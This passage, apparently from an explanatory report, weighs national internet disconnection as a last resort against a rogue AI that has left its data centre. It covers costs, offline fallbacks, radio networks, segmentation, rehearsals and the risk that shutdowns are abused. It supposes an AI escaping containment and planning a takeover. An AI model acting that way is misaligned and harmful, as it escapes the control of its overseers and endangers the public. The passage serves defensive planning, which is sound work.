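| National disconnection | Hours in a prepared country | Traffic across the border, or all traffic | Most of the economy loses services |

The training caps are the most direct of these measures for slowing developers, and disconnecting the internet is a very indirect substitute. It makes sense to start containing a rogue AI at the model and its data centre. Disconnection becomes a serious option only when the AI has left that data centre and investigators cannot find the buildings it moved to.

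### Making disconnection less costly

Preparation lowers C in the break-even test and can raise q. Halving the cost of the 60-day shutdown to $100 billion would reduce the break-even chance from 7.7 to 3.8 per cent. If the country had a 1 per cent chance each year of needing such a shutdown, the saving would average $1 billion a year. Much of this work would also help in storms, cable breaks and ordinary cyberattacks, so it could be worth doing even for people who think a rogue AI is very unlikely.

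Offline fallbacks reduce the damage most directly. Card terminals that store payments, pharmacies with paper copies of prescriptions and hospitals with records on site can keep working for some days. Gruetzemacher gives priority to food, medicines and backup power, since failures there would kill the most people. Companies that depend on one AI model can arrange a backup from another provider or run a small model on their own computers. ITPro reports that small firms are most at risk, because they are more likely to rely on the same few models and have less money for alternatives.

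The people in charge also need a way to communicate during a disconnection. The US government coordinates a network of short-wave radio stations, called SHARES, for use when phone and internet services fail. Network engineers need something similar. During the Rogers outage, staff lost access to the network they were trying to repair.

Segmentation means dividing a network into parts that can each keep working when operators separate them in an emergency. A hospital could keep its monitors, records and pharmacy on one segment and its email on another, then cut off only the email. The hard part is finding hidden dependencies, such as a door lock or a login service that contacts a distant server. Operators usually discover these only when they disconnect something. A rehearsal should therefore record who can disconnect a segment, how long that takes, what stops working and how long it takes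 to restore everything.

In an ambitious rehearsal in November 2018, the American defence research agency DARPA had utility engineers restart a dead power grid on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, while a team of hackers attacked it. No country has published a comparable exercise for its whole internet with an AI as the opponent. Starting with a city or a single industry would be more realistic, and operators could schedule the exercise for a night with little traffic.

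Gruetzemacher also expects that an AI considering a takeover would be less sure of success if people could cope without their networks. This is speculative, since it assumes an AI that plans this way and knows about the preparations. More immediately, leaders who expect a shutdown to do manageable harm will be readier to order one. That is useful in a real emergency, but it also makes a shutdown more tempting during protests or an election. Such abuse would be harder if orders expired after a few days unless a court or parliament renewed them. Iran kept most of its people offline for almost three months in 2026 without needing approval from either.
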